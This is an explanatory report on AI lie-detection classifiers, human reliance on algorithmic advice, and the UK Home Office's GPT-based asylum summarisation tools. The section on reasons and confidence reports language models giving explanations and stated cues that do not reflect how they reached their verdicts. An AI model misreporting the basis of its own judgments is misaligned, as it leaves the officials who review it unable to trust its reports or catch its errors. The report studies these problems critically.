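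Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that liars say "I" less often than honest people do in individualistic cultures, but more often in collectivistic ones. A classifier that learned the first pattern could misjudge people from collectivistic cultures. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite research showing that people speaking a second language may give simpler and less detailed accounts even when they are honest, because speaking it takes more mental effort. Many classifiers associate short, plain accounts with lying, so they could misjudge these speakers too.

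Miah and colleagues found that language models, when explaining their verdicts, also often cited hesitation, filler words such as "um", and vagueness as signs of deception. When judging statements about people whom the speakers liked or disliked, Llama 3.1 mentioned vagueness 16 times. It called the speaker deceptive every time and was wrong in 11 cases. One of these speakers had said "that whole reason" without explaining what the reason was.

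People who stammer or are searching for a word in a foreign language may hesitate a lot, and trauma or a disability that affects memory can make an honest account vague. Such people may therefore be wrongly flagged more often than others, but Miah and colleagues did not compare groups of speakers, so their results cannot show how often this happens. A model might also treat non-standard grammar as a sign of carelessness or dishonesty, but none of these experiments compared honest speakers of a standard dialect with honest speakers of another.

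A developer could test whether a model's verdicts depend on how a person speaks by rewriting accounts known to be true in different dialects or with more hesitations, then counting how often the verdict changes. The test requires no examples of lies. There is good reason to expect some changes, because *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) showed that rewording a statement can change a trained classifier's verdict. Software could therefore flag an honest person because of an interpreter's or a police officer's choice of words.

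### Reasons and confidence

An official could read a prompted model's written reasons and reject bad ones, but this safeguard works only if the reasons reflect how the model reached its verdict.

One reason for doubt is the order of the text. Miah and colleagues had models give the label first and the justification afterwards, and Velutharambath and colleagues did the same in their simple instructions. A justification generated after the label cannot have contributed to it, so the model is producing a plausible defence of an answer it has already given.

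Some of Mistral 7B's explanations for its verdicts contradict one another. Velutharambath and colleagues told the model that a writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy. It still labelled two conflicting arguments "truthful", one for "correctly" explaining that camels' humps contain fat and the other for "correctly" explaining that they contain water. Only the second writer believed what they had written. Across the English and German arguments, the model often cited accurate facts as its reason for labelling deceptive arguments truthful.

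Papantoniou and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which verbal cues had been important to their decisions. Both often named pronouns and positive or negative language, but neither used these cues in a way that separated lies from truths. Llama 3.1 also named cues outside the list it had been told to choose from. Models' descriptions of video can be unreliable too. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described a woman in one trial clip as making minimal hand gestures, but the clip's annotators had recorded complex hand movements.

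Having the model reason before it answers solves the problem of order, but the reasoning can still leave out influences on the result, such as a suspicious tone in the instructions. Reasoning first also doesn't reliably improve the verdict. Miah and colleagues found that giving the label first worked better. On the trial transcripts, even asking for a justification after the label lowered the accuracy of all three text models.

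In Markowitz and Levine's 2026 experiment, the theory in the instructions affected the style of the models' explanations much more than the models' accuracy. The explanations contained more words such as "because" and "know" under the two theories with the highest accuracy on lies. Psychologists use such words as a rough measure of mental effort in people, and Markowitz and Levine suggest that the increase might reflect effort by the models. It could also reflect the instructions, since a model told to look for details will have more to discuss.

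A model's stated confidence needs the same caution, because the model generates a figure such as 90% in the same way as the rest of its answer. Some software instead reports the probability that the model assigned to the word "deceptive", but this measures how likely the model was to produce that word rather than the alternatives. Neither number can be trusted as the chance that the person lied until someone has checked many statements scored at 90% and found that about nine in ten were lies. That check requires knowing which statements were lies, and its result would apply only to settings where lies are about as common, as VeriPol's percentages showed.

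Simple classifiers are easier to inspect, which is partly why Loconte and colleagues prefer them for decisions with serious consequences. These classifiers calculate their results directly from their weights, so outsiders could see from VeriPol's weights that it penalised short reports. They could not find such a fault in the same way from a prompted model's explanation.

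## What people do when an algorithm says someone is lying

Agencies that use software to judge truthfulness usually promise that a person, the "human in the loop", will make the final decision. This protects honest people only if the decision-maker can recognise the software's mistakes. In several online experiments, participants received a machine's advice about whether a stranger was lying. They sometimes followed bad advice, often overruled good advice, and were poor at telling the two apart.

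### Weekend plans and 2,040 judges

For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 986 people to describe something they planned to do the next weekend. Each person then wrote a false statement presenting somebody else's plan as their own. Writers could earn a £2 bonus if a later participant believed them. Removing people whose texts were too short or ignored the instructions left 1,536 statements, half of them false.

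The lies are hard to spot. In a pair of examples from von Schenk and colleagues, a person who was really going to Disney World looked forward to trying foods from different countries at a festival there. Another, who was lying about going, claimed to be checking the weather before the trip because ice storms had been closing airports in North Carolina.

The researchers fine-tuned the small language model BERT to label the statements. They trained it on four fifths of the statements, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every statement. The classifier was 66.86% accurate, somewhat below the 74.4% average for text classifiers. It caught 80.78% of the lies but also labelled 47.06% of the true statements as lies.

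The researchers then recruited 2,040 other people as judges. Each read one statement, typically about 70 words long, and decided whether it was true. A correct answer earned £0.50. The judges knew that half the statements were lies, and that accusing a writer of lying could cost that person the bonus.

There were four groups of 510 judges. One group had no algorithm, and another always saw the classifier's verdict. Judges in the other two groups could request the verdict for £0.05, but in one of these groups the researchers blocked every request and refunded the money. They used the blocked group to test whether people who want a machine's advice are more inclined to accuse others even without it.

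The table gives the results. The numbers of lies and true statements judged false follow from the percentages that von Schenk and colleagues report.

| Group | Statements judged false | Lies judged false (of 255) | True statements judged false (of 255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19.22% | 40 | 58 | 46.47% |
| Verdict always shown | 30.39% | 94 | 61 | 56.47% |
| Verdict requested but blocked | 23.14% | 55 | 63 | 48.43% |
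| Verdict given on request | 31.76% | 83 | 79 | 50.78% |
| Classifier alone | 63.92% | 206 | 120 | 66.86% |

Without an algorithm, the judges rarely accused anyone of lying, and most of their accusations were wrong. Judges who always saw the classifier's verdict accused more than twice as many liars, while the number of honest writers they accused barely rose. This was the best result for lie-detection software in the experiment, and it happened because the judges followed only 40.18% of the classifier's "false" verdicts, compared with 86.96% of its "true" ones.

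However, the participants showed little sign of spotting the classifier's errors. If they had reacted only to its verdict and learned nothing from the statement, they would have accused about 89 liars and 66 honest writers. They actually accused 94 liars and 61 honest writers. They rejected most of the classifier's accusations, but were almost as likely to reject a correct one as a mistaken one.

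When the advice was optional, 31.37% of judges asked for it. Those judges followed 84.91% of the "false" verdicts and accused 58.13% of the writers, while judges who did not ask accused 19.71%. In the blocked group, the judges who asked accused 28.05% and the others 20.81%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the accusations came mainly from the advice, not from a suspicious temperament in the people who wanted it. The group with optional advice as a whole did no better than guessing and accused 79 honest writers, compared with 58 in the group with no algorithm.

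Von Schenk and colleagues infer that most judges who saw the verdict without asking for it ignored it. The figures are consistent with this. If about 31% of that group followed the verdicts as closely as the judges who paid for them, the rest must have accused similar shares of writers after either verdict, about 20% after "false" and 16% after "true". But paying for advice, even £0.05, may make people more inclined to follow it, and the researchers accept that a free tool might attract more users who follow it less.

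### Does the machine take the blame?

According to von Schenk and colleagues, people hold back from accusing others of lying because a false accusation can give an honest person a reputation as a liar, and the accuser may have to answer for the damage. People are also bad at detecting lies, so it is safer to say nothing. When a machine has classified a statement as a lie, accusers risk less because they can shift some of the responsibility onto the machine.

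A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that judges wanted the £0.50, and following the classifier's "false" verdicts gave them the best chance of earning it. Half the statements were lies, and 63.19% of those verdicts were correct. The researchers had not told the judges how accurate the classifier was, but they had described it as "state-of-the-art". Judges were more likely to ask for the verdict if they thought the algorithm was better at the task than they were. How guilty they said they would feel after a false accusation did not predict whether they asked. This is what we would expect if they mostly wanted to be right, though a single question about guilt at the end of a four-minute task is a crude measure.

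The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it never varied how much blame a judge would face. Researchers could vary this by requiring some judges to explain an accusation to the writer. If advice increased accusations more among those judges, that would support the idea that people use the machine's advice to deflect blame.

### Overruling a better detector

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, found that people could cancel out a classifier's advantage by adjusting its scores. They collected 1,640 true and false statements about plans for the coming week and trained a classifier that was 69% accurate on new ones. Judges then rated statements on a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". For some judges, the slider started at the classifier's score and they could move it freely. These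 judges were about 50% accurate, the same as judges who had no help.

The judges did help honest writers, reducing the share of true statements labelled deceptive from the classifier's 40% to 24%. But they judged only 25% of the lies deceptive, so their accusations were almost no evidence of lying. Their ratings corrected 51 of the classifier's 95 errors and reversed 114 of its 215 correct labels, a little over half in each case and about what coin tosses would have done.

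Other judges could move the slider by no more than 10 points. Accuracy stayed at 67%, and the share of true statements judged deceptive fell to 26%, but the share of lies caught also fell, from 76% to 60%. This may be preferable where a false accusation is the worse mistake. But an agency could probably get much the same result without reviewers by raising the classifier's threshold.

Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would notice things a word-counting program cannot. For example, a reader who knows London might doubt someone who plans to take the Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. The judges may have had few such chances, since they knew nothing about the writers' lives. They did not help with borderline cases either. On 180 statements that the classifier had rated 40% to 60% likely to be lies, it was right 62% of the time, while the judges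 who could overrule it were right 55% of the time. This counts against the common plan of having software decide the clear cases and people the doubtful ones.

A later experiment used stories closer to an insurer's work. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 373 people who read accounts of events such as surgery and car accidents, along with a possible motive for lying, such as a bigger insurance payment. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from a fictitious AI system. The researchers set its verdicts to be right either 54% or 89% of the time, and participants knew which.

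On a 100-point scale, participants moved the accusations an average of 19 points towards "truthful", but the favourable verdicts only 5 points towards "deceptive". They moved the most confident accusations furthest. The researchers measured performance by how reliably lies received more deceptive ratings than truths, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The better system scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its ratings. The worse one scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 after adjustment, a difference that could be due to chance.

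The researchers suggest that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies and are wary of accusing someone falsely. However, part of the effect of confidence may come from the scale, because someone who ignored the AI and always left the slider near the middle would also depart furthest from its most confident verdicts. The drop from 0.90 to 0.76 is relative to a hypothetical detector. Prompted models have often been closer to the 54% version, whose results people neither improved nor worsened.

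### Bad advice and early advice

People also follow poor advice if nobody tells them it is poor. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants chose the contestant they thought was genuine, then saw an AI's choice and could switch to it. The AI's choices came from GPT-4, but the researchers selected them so that one, two or three out of five were correct.

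Participants who did not know the AI's accuracy switched to its answer in 22% of cases when it was 20% accurate and in 25% when it was 60% accurate. They expected it to be about 60% accurate whichever version they had. The worst version lowered participants' accuracy by five percentage points, to 26%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing. Participants who were told its accuracy switched less often and avoided the loss. The best version raised participants' accuracy by about ten points whether or not they knew how accurate it was.

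Disclosure is therefore a cheap and useful safeguard, provided the agency knows how accurate the tool is on its own cases.

An algorithm's judgment also influences people more when they see it before the other evidence than after. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed people clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show whose finalists almost always promise to split the prize, although 46% try to steal all of it. An algorithm flagged some contestants as very likely to steal. On average, viewers put the chance that these contestants would steal at 43.7% without the flag, 52.5% if they saw the flag after the clip, and 64.7% if they saw it before.

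Three quarters of the flags in this experiment were correct, so showing them early helped. Viewers' accuracy on the contestants flagged as likely to steal rose from 40.7% to 60.9% when they saw the flag first, compared with 46.9% when it came afterwards. If the flags had been less accurate, viewers' openness to early advice would presumably have done harm. An official who finds a warning at the top of a file is in the same position as the viewers who saw the flag first.

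### From paid strangers to officials

The people judging truthfulness in these experiments were mostly members of the public recruited online. They could not ask questions or look anything up, and a mistake cost them pennies. An asylum official can ask questions and look things up, and must usually give written reasons that a court may later examine. The extra information might make officials much better at catching a machine's errors, because they would not be relying only on the text the software had scored.

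Officials whose job includes disbelieving others may also start out more suspicious and have less of the reluctance to accuse that protected honest writers in these experiments. The two Spanish officers who judged robbery reports for VeriPol's developers disbelieved many of the true ones. A mistaken flag would confirm the doubts such an official already had. Refusing a claim is also a routine part of the job, so it may not feel like the personal accusation that von Schenk and colleagues had in mind.

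Whether staff choose to get the advice may also matter. Spanish investigators decided when to consult VeriPol, much like the judges who could request a verdict. If they behaved like those judges, the officers who used it would have been the ones most likely to believe it.

Research on professionals making other kinds of judgment gives mixed results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite a study of American judges who received computer predictions of reoffending. The predictions changed some sentences but had no net effect on how many people went to prison or for how long. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly low grade if they thought it came from AI rather than a person. The grading study is closer to a wrongful accusation, though a bad grade is much less serious than a refused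 asylum claim.

Reviewers may also accept advice selectively. A summary of *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports that participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An agency that counted only total overrides could miss this, because a reasonable total might include very few for one group.

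### Checking whether review works

The number of overrides doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors. Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges constantly overruled the classifier without improving accuracy. An agency needs to know how often its staff reject mistaken flags and how often they reject correct ones, which it can measure only in cases where it knows the truth. It could mix some of these cases into the ordinary workload, including honest accounts that the software wrongly flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using known errors to train reviewers. It also says that reviewers need to know they may override the system and must not be penalized in their careers for the time this takes.

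*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the legal problem of proving automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. Someone challenging a single decision can rarely prove it from that decision alone, because the official might have reached the same conclusion unaided. Time stamps could help by showing, for instance, that an official approved a long series of recommendations within seconds of opening each file.

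On present evidence, a reviewer who has only the information the software had is a weak safeguard. They may reduce false accusations by being generally trusting, but will not reliably identify the people the software misjudged. Review is more likely to work when the official has independent evidence and forms a view before seeing the software's output. Forming a view first is difficult when that output is a summary the official reads in order to form one. The British Home Office relies on human review of such summaries, but Johari (2026) points out that they contain no references to the interview transcript that would help an official find mistakes.

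## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives its asylum caseworkers two AI tools, neither of which judges whether a claimant is telling the truth. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses asylum interview transcripts, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers caseworkers' questions about official policy on the claimant's country. All decision-makers have had APS since July 2025 and ACS since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group. The group's documents indicate that both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that no published government document names the model.

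### A long queue and inexperienced staff

The government was trying to clear a backlog of around 100,000 cases when it began testing the tools in 2024, according to a WIRED story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The backlog had shrunk to 64,426 in 2025, including 33,595 that had waited more than six months, according to AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a European database on asylum systems.

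Caseworkers were making many mistakes before they had either tool. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, reported that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors", according to ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom*. Judges decided 14,117 appeals in 2025, of which 39.5% succeeded. More than 80,000 people were waiting for an asylum appeal at the end of that year, ECRE also reports.

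Many caseworkers leave before they have gained much experience. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the government's borders inspector found that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job. A new caseworker with a 50-page transcript and little knowledge of the applicant's country has an obvious use for a summary and a search tool.

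### From interview to decision

A caseworker preparing for an interview can ask APS about the claimant's country in a chat window. APS searches the Home Office's country policy notes and related information requests, and generates an answer with references. After the interview, the claimant may correct the transcript. The minister then responsible told Parliament in *Asylum* (Norris 2026) that the Home Office does not use AI to produce these transcripts.

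ACS summarises the transcript, and the caseworker reads the summary to learn or recall what the case is about. The claimant never sees it. According to another answer by Norris, the caseworker must then read all the evidence before deciding the claim. While writing the decision, the caseworker can consult APS again but must also open the full policy note.

Both tools generate new text for the caseworker to read, though neither gives a verdict. An ordinary search of the transcript would show the claimant's recorded words, but ACS, as Johari puts it, reconstructs the account instead of retrieving it, and does not mark where its version differs from the original. Officials test an account partly by its consistency and detail, and a summary can change how consistent and detailed the account appears.

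### How a summary can create a contradiction

In an invented case, a man says in his written statement that soldiers detained him twice, in spring 2022 and in June 2023, and beat him the second time. At his interview he says, "The first time was March, I think, or maybe April. They let me go the next morning. The second time, in June the year after, they beat me."

His two accounts agree. But the summary might read, "The applicant was detained and beaten in March 2022." Every detail comes from his answer, but the summary attaches the beating to the wrong detention and omits his doubt about the month. A caseworker who compares the summary with the written statement will think he has changed the date of the beating by 15 months. If a letter from his sister dates the first arrest to April, he will also seem to contradict a witness, although he told the interviewer that it might have been April.

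This could seriously damage his claim, because officials often treat inconsistency as a sign of lying. If the caseworker also finds a small discrepancy of the kind common in honest accounts, the false contradiction may seem to confirm that the man is lying.

A caseworker who checked the transcript would find the mistake, but would first need a reason to doubt the summary. The summaries in the 2024 pilot had no references to the transcript, so checking a sentence meant searching through dozens of pages. If the Home Office refused the claim and cited the contradiction, the man or his lawyer could point to the transcript on appeal.

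An omission is harder to challenge than a false statement. If the man described the cell and the guard who brought him water, but the summary left both out, a caseworker who relied on it might call his account vague and refuse his claim. The refusal would contain no false statement for his lawyer to correct.

Errors in a summary can also help a claimant. If someone gave two incompatible dates for the same event and the summary included only one, the caseworker might miss the contradiction. The published figures on ACS do not show how often its mistakes help or harm claimants.

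APS can also affect whether officials believe a claimant, because they compare the claimant's story with what they know about the country. Suppose a policy note says police protection is generally available except in some rural districts. If APS leaves out the exception, a woman from one of those districts who says the police turned her away will seem less believable. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that the policy notes are themselves summaries and slow to update, so APS produces "summaries of summaries". The rule that caseworkers must open the full note would prevent such omissions from misleading them if they followed it carefully, but the note itself could still be outdated.

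### What the 2024 pilot measured

The Home Office tested its Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool in two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers had summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had them and 15 did not. Across both phases, they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that decision-makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. In a separate pilot, the Asylum Policy Search (APS) tool saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 when writing the decision.

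Technical specialists checked every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% because the summaries were inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

The pilot's most reassuring result was that quality reviewers upheld similar proportions of decisions in the two groups, and none of their reasons for rejecting a decision concerned ACS. But the caseworkers had received only summaries that the specialists had approved, so the result is weak evidence about live use, where caseworkers receive the faulty ones too. The evaluation also omits the number of decisions that the reviewers examined.

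The evaluation reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the ACS summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so this is about six caseworkers. The 5% who were not confident in the accuracy of APS were about two of 39 respondents. These numbers are too small to show what caseworkers in general think of the tools. Of the ACS respondents, 42% thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information, which suggests that many of the others had some complaint about length or content.

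The Home Office interviewed 11 users after the second phase, and none thought that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people often misjudge what has influenced them. According to the evaluation, there was no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the pilot was too small to test properly for differences between other groups.

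Illingworth argues that ministers cannot easily claim both that caseworkers read everything and that ACS saves 23 minutes, because the saving is in time spent reviewing the transcript. On this view, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. The two claims may conflict less than this suggests, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and users described the summary as a refresher. But a caseworker who skips pages also finishes sooner, and the evaluation does not report how much of each transcript anyone read.

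### Forty-five failures among 203 summaries

After ACS went live, Home Office specialists continued to check some summaries. They examined 203 from April to July 2026, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth. The figures do not include outcomes for the other 19.

According to a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, which Illingworth quotes, a summary failed if the specialists considered it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scored it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. They also scored relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score could not by itself make a summary fail. The test may still have caught some omissions, because a specialist could judge a summary with a serious omission to be not useful.

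Summaries that failed or raised some other concern went to a second review. Of the 56 reviewed again, 30 failed, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If all 45 initial failures were among the 56, the second reviewers cleared at least 15 of them. Open Rights Group gives failure rates of 22% at the first stage and 15% at the second, both as shares of the original 203 summaries.

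If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28% for first-stage failures and roughly 11% to 20% for second-stage failures. The Home Office has not shown that the sample was random. If specialists chose difficult or suspicious cases, the rates for all summaries could be lower.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but this does not prove that the tool became less accurate, because the standards were different. The pilot removed summaries for inaccuracy or missing information, while the live test also failed those that were not useful, and did not automatically fail those that omitted important facts. Home Office specialists still rejected a substantial share of the summaries they checked, using a standard the department had set.

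Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not published the total, so the group assumed about 70,000 summaries over four months, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month. The real total may be much lower, because ACS became operational only on 27 April and EIN reports that decisions had fallen sharply by then. But even if the total were 20,000, the specialists would have checked about 1%.

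Checking a small share of the summaries can still give a good estimate of the error rate, because precision depends mainly on the number checked. The bigger problem is that caseworkers received nearly all the others without a specialist checking them. If 22% of 20,000 summaries would have failed a check, caseworkers received about 4,400 faulty ones. If there were 70,000 summaries, they received about 15,400. Many of these faults may not have affected a decision, because they were minor or because the caseworker read the transcript.

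Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months. If the failure rate in the sample is close to the true rate, caseworkers either missed most of the faulty summaries or noticed them without reporting them. The usual quality check on decisions is unlikely to catch them either. It covers whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted, and Illingworth reports that it does not cover the summary itself.

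There is even less information about the accuracy of APS. Pilot users judged that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, but the evaluation contains no error rate based on comparing its answers with the policy notes. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing APS. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped, according to EIN.

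### The barristers' opinion

In March 2026 three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, assessed whether the tools are lawful in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The law requires caseworkers to consider all the material facts, which come from the claimant's interview and from information about the country. ACS summarises the interview, and APS summarises the country information. The barristers warn that either tool could filter out a crucial fact before a caseworker sees it.

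They conclude that failing to tell applicants about the tools is likely to be unlawful, according to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. Part of their argument is that procedural fairness generally requires officials to let people answer points that may count against them. Although the man in the invented case could answer an accusation that he changed a date, he could not correct the summary that led the caseworker to believe it, because he would not know the summary existed.

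Claimants may also have an argument under data protection law, which allows people to have inaccurate personal data corrected. According to the opinion, the Home Office may breach this law if it gives claimants no chance to correct the summaries of their interviews.

The opinion also covers the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and religions, among other groups. The barristers found no adequate assessment of whether the tools discriminate. The Home Office says it completed equality assessments before the pilots and that these show that it complied with the duty. In April a junior minister said in *Asylum* (Tapp 2026) that the department intended to publish updated versions once ACS was in use. Illingworth found that it had not published them by late October.

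The barristers also assess the tools against the government's own AI Playbook, under which departments should understand the limits of their AI systems, keep meaningful human control and be open about what they use. The Playbook is guidance, not legislation, but the barristers think it is relevant to how existing laws apply to government AI. They conclude that the Home Office was departing from it in significant respects, or that there were serious concerns that it was.

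Open Rights Group, which commissioned the opinion, campaigns against these tools, and the barristers had to rely on public information. A court that could see the prompts, training material and caseworkers' records might take a different view of accuracy and human control. The argument about notice depends much less on those records, because ministers have confirmed that they don't tell claimants about the tools.

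### What the Home Office says and what it withholds

The Home Office's main defence is that people decide every claim, which ministers call the "human in the loop" principle. Its spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers use AI "only to assist in navigating interview records and policy information" and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". Human review is a good safeguard against the merged dates in the invented case if caseworkers read the whole transcript with care. But Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, point out that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against its source, and someone can read both documents without comparing them. The lie-detection experiments also suggest that people catch a machine's mistakes less reliably than agencies tend to assume.

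The minister responded to the concern about secrecy by saying that the Home Office has never told claimants about its internal processes or tools. Norris said "this has not changed with the incorporation of AI elements into caseworking". Turley confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. This is partly reasonable, since a claimant would not normally see a caseworker's private notes either. But caseworkers who take notes have read or heard the original words, while those who start with an AI summary don't see them until they open the transcript.

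Alsherif and Deen reported in June that the Home Office had confirmed it did not follow the AI Playbook's principles, and had cited the pilots in its explanation. The pilots took place before the government published the Playbook in February 2025, but both tools went into full use afterwards. Alsherif and Deen also criticised the training as a generic course called "AI for all". In his April answer, Norris mentioned that course but added that caseworkers had received "comprehensive training" on APS before its launch. He gave no details of what that training covered, and APS still had no standard operating procedure.

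By October, Open Rights Group had obtained information through 11 parliamentary questions, two ministerial letters and a series of freedom of information requests. The Home Office refused to release the prompts that govern the summaries, and released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether ACS is instructed to preserve a claimant's expressions of doubt or to keep separate events apart. According to Illingworth, the department refused five of the ten freedom of information requests because of the cost of answering them.

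Neither tool appeared on the government's public register of algorithmic tools, though the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had all registered their summarising tools. The Home Office replied that development had begun before registration became compulsory and that it was completing the records retrospectively. It also had no plans for an independent audit because, it said, the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration". That is a weaker reason for postponing an audit now that the department uses ACS beyond a pilot.

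### Whether the tools have reduced the wait

The number of people awaiting an initial decision halved in the year to June 2026, according to WIRED. ACS could not have contributed much, because it became operational only about two months before the period ended. APS was available for almost all of the year, but its effect cannot be separated in these figures from the effects of changes in staffing, policy or the number of new claims.

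Open Rights Group argues that decisions have slowed. It found that the monthly number of substantive initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures do not show that the tools caused delays. A smaller queue can also mean fewer decisions, and caseworkers may have been clearing older claims, which would raise the average wait. But the figures also do not support ministers' claim that the tools are speeding up the system.

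Even if caseworkers save as much time as in the pilots, the effect will be modest. Saving an hour on each of the 64,426 claims in the 2025 backlog would equal about a year's work for 40 caseworkers, at 1,600 hours each. The Home Office lost more than 20 times that many decision-makers between April 2024 and May 2025. Faulty summaries would also reduce the saving if they led to more refusals that claimants successfully appealed.

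### The inspector and the data regulator

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent evaluation, and it has asked for an inspection by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. WIRED reported in October that the inspector was considering one and had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for the following year. The inspector's office would not confirm this, but told WIRED it was aware of concerns about the tools. It also pointed to its 2025 finding that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool "were varied".

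The Information Commission, Britain's data regulator, is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they received. The group and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, have also sent the regulator their wider findings.

In a separate case in July, a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED did not report whether ACS or APS was involved. If the judge was right, the department's human checks failed to catch the invented document.

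The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations of their rollout. WIRED identified the model behind the tools as GPT-4, not GPT-4o, and reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. The Home Office may therefore have to replace the model and evaluate the new one, in which case the failure rate from April to July would no longer describe the summaries caseworkers receive.

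## Machine checks of asylum claims in Denmark, the United States and Germany

Software in Denmark, the United States and Germany has had narrower uses in asylum claims than the British tools, which prepare material for a caseworker to read. Danish researchers have tested whether language models can determine from a written ruling if an appeals board believed the applicant. The American immigration service has a tool that looks for applications with similar stories, and German officials use software that estimates an applicant's origin from their accent. None of this software assesses whether a whole account is true, but a similar story or an unexpected accent can easily lead an official to disbelieve someone.

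### What the Danish models had to find

When the Danish Immigration Service rejects an asylum application, the case goes automatically to the Refugee Appeals Board. The board publishes summaries of selected decisions, about 600 words long on average, which set out the applicant's story and the board's reasoning. In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could label the board's view of the applicant's credibility. The label was "positive" if the board accepted the core of the account, "negative" if it rejected the core, and "absent" if it never decided whether to believe the account.

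The models identified the board's conclusions and did not judge whether applicants were telling the truth. If the board had wrongly disbelieved an honest applicant, the correct label was still "negative", so a high score is no evidence that a model can detect lies. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn against using the labels to assess applicants' claims or to automate decisions.

The outcome of an appeal does not reliably show whether the board believed the applicant. In 2019 the board believed a gay Coptic Christian from Egypt whose father had threatened to kill him, but refused him asylum because a majority thought he could live in Cairo, away from his father. In 2021 it rejected most of what a 63-year-old Syrian woman said about her family's political activities. It still let her stay because most of her children lived in Denmark and she had nobody in Syria, so refusing would have breached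 her right to private and family life. The board also sometimes reasons that a claim would fail even if the story were true, without saying whether it believes the story.

Two specialists in Danish refugee law wrote detailed instructions for the labels, refining them on 73 decisions until they agreed on every one. They then labelled another 200 decisions independently and agreed on 196. Given how often each expert used each label, they would have agreed on about 37% of the decisions by chance. Researchers allow for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

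κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two experts, this is (0.98 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.97. A third expert settled the four disputed decisions.

### Twenty-one models and 30 prompts

All 21 models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. An office could therefore use them without sending confidential files to an outside company. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers did not test the leading commercial models.

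Each prompt had a background part, which came in six versions, and a task part, which came in five. The background ranged from nothing to a full explanation of credibility assessment with typical Danish phrases and difficult cases. One version of the task asked only for a label, and another added three labelled examples. A third asked whether the board had assessed credibility and, if so, whether its view was positive or negative. The other two had the model reason before answering.

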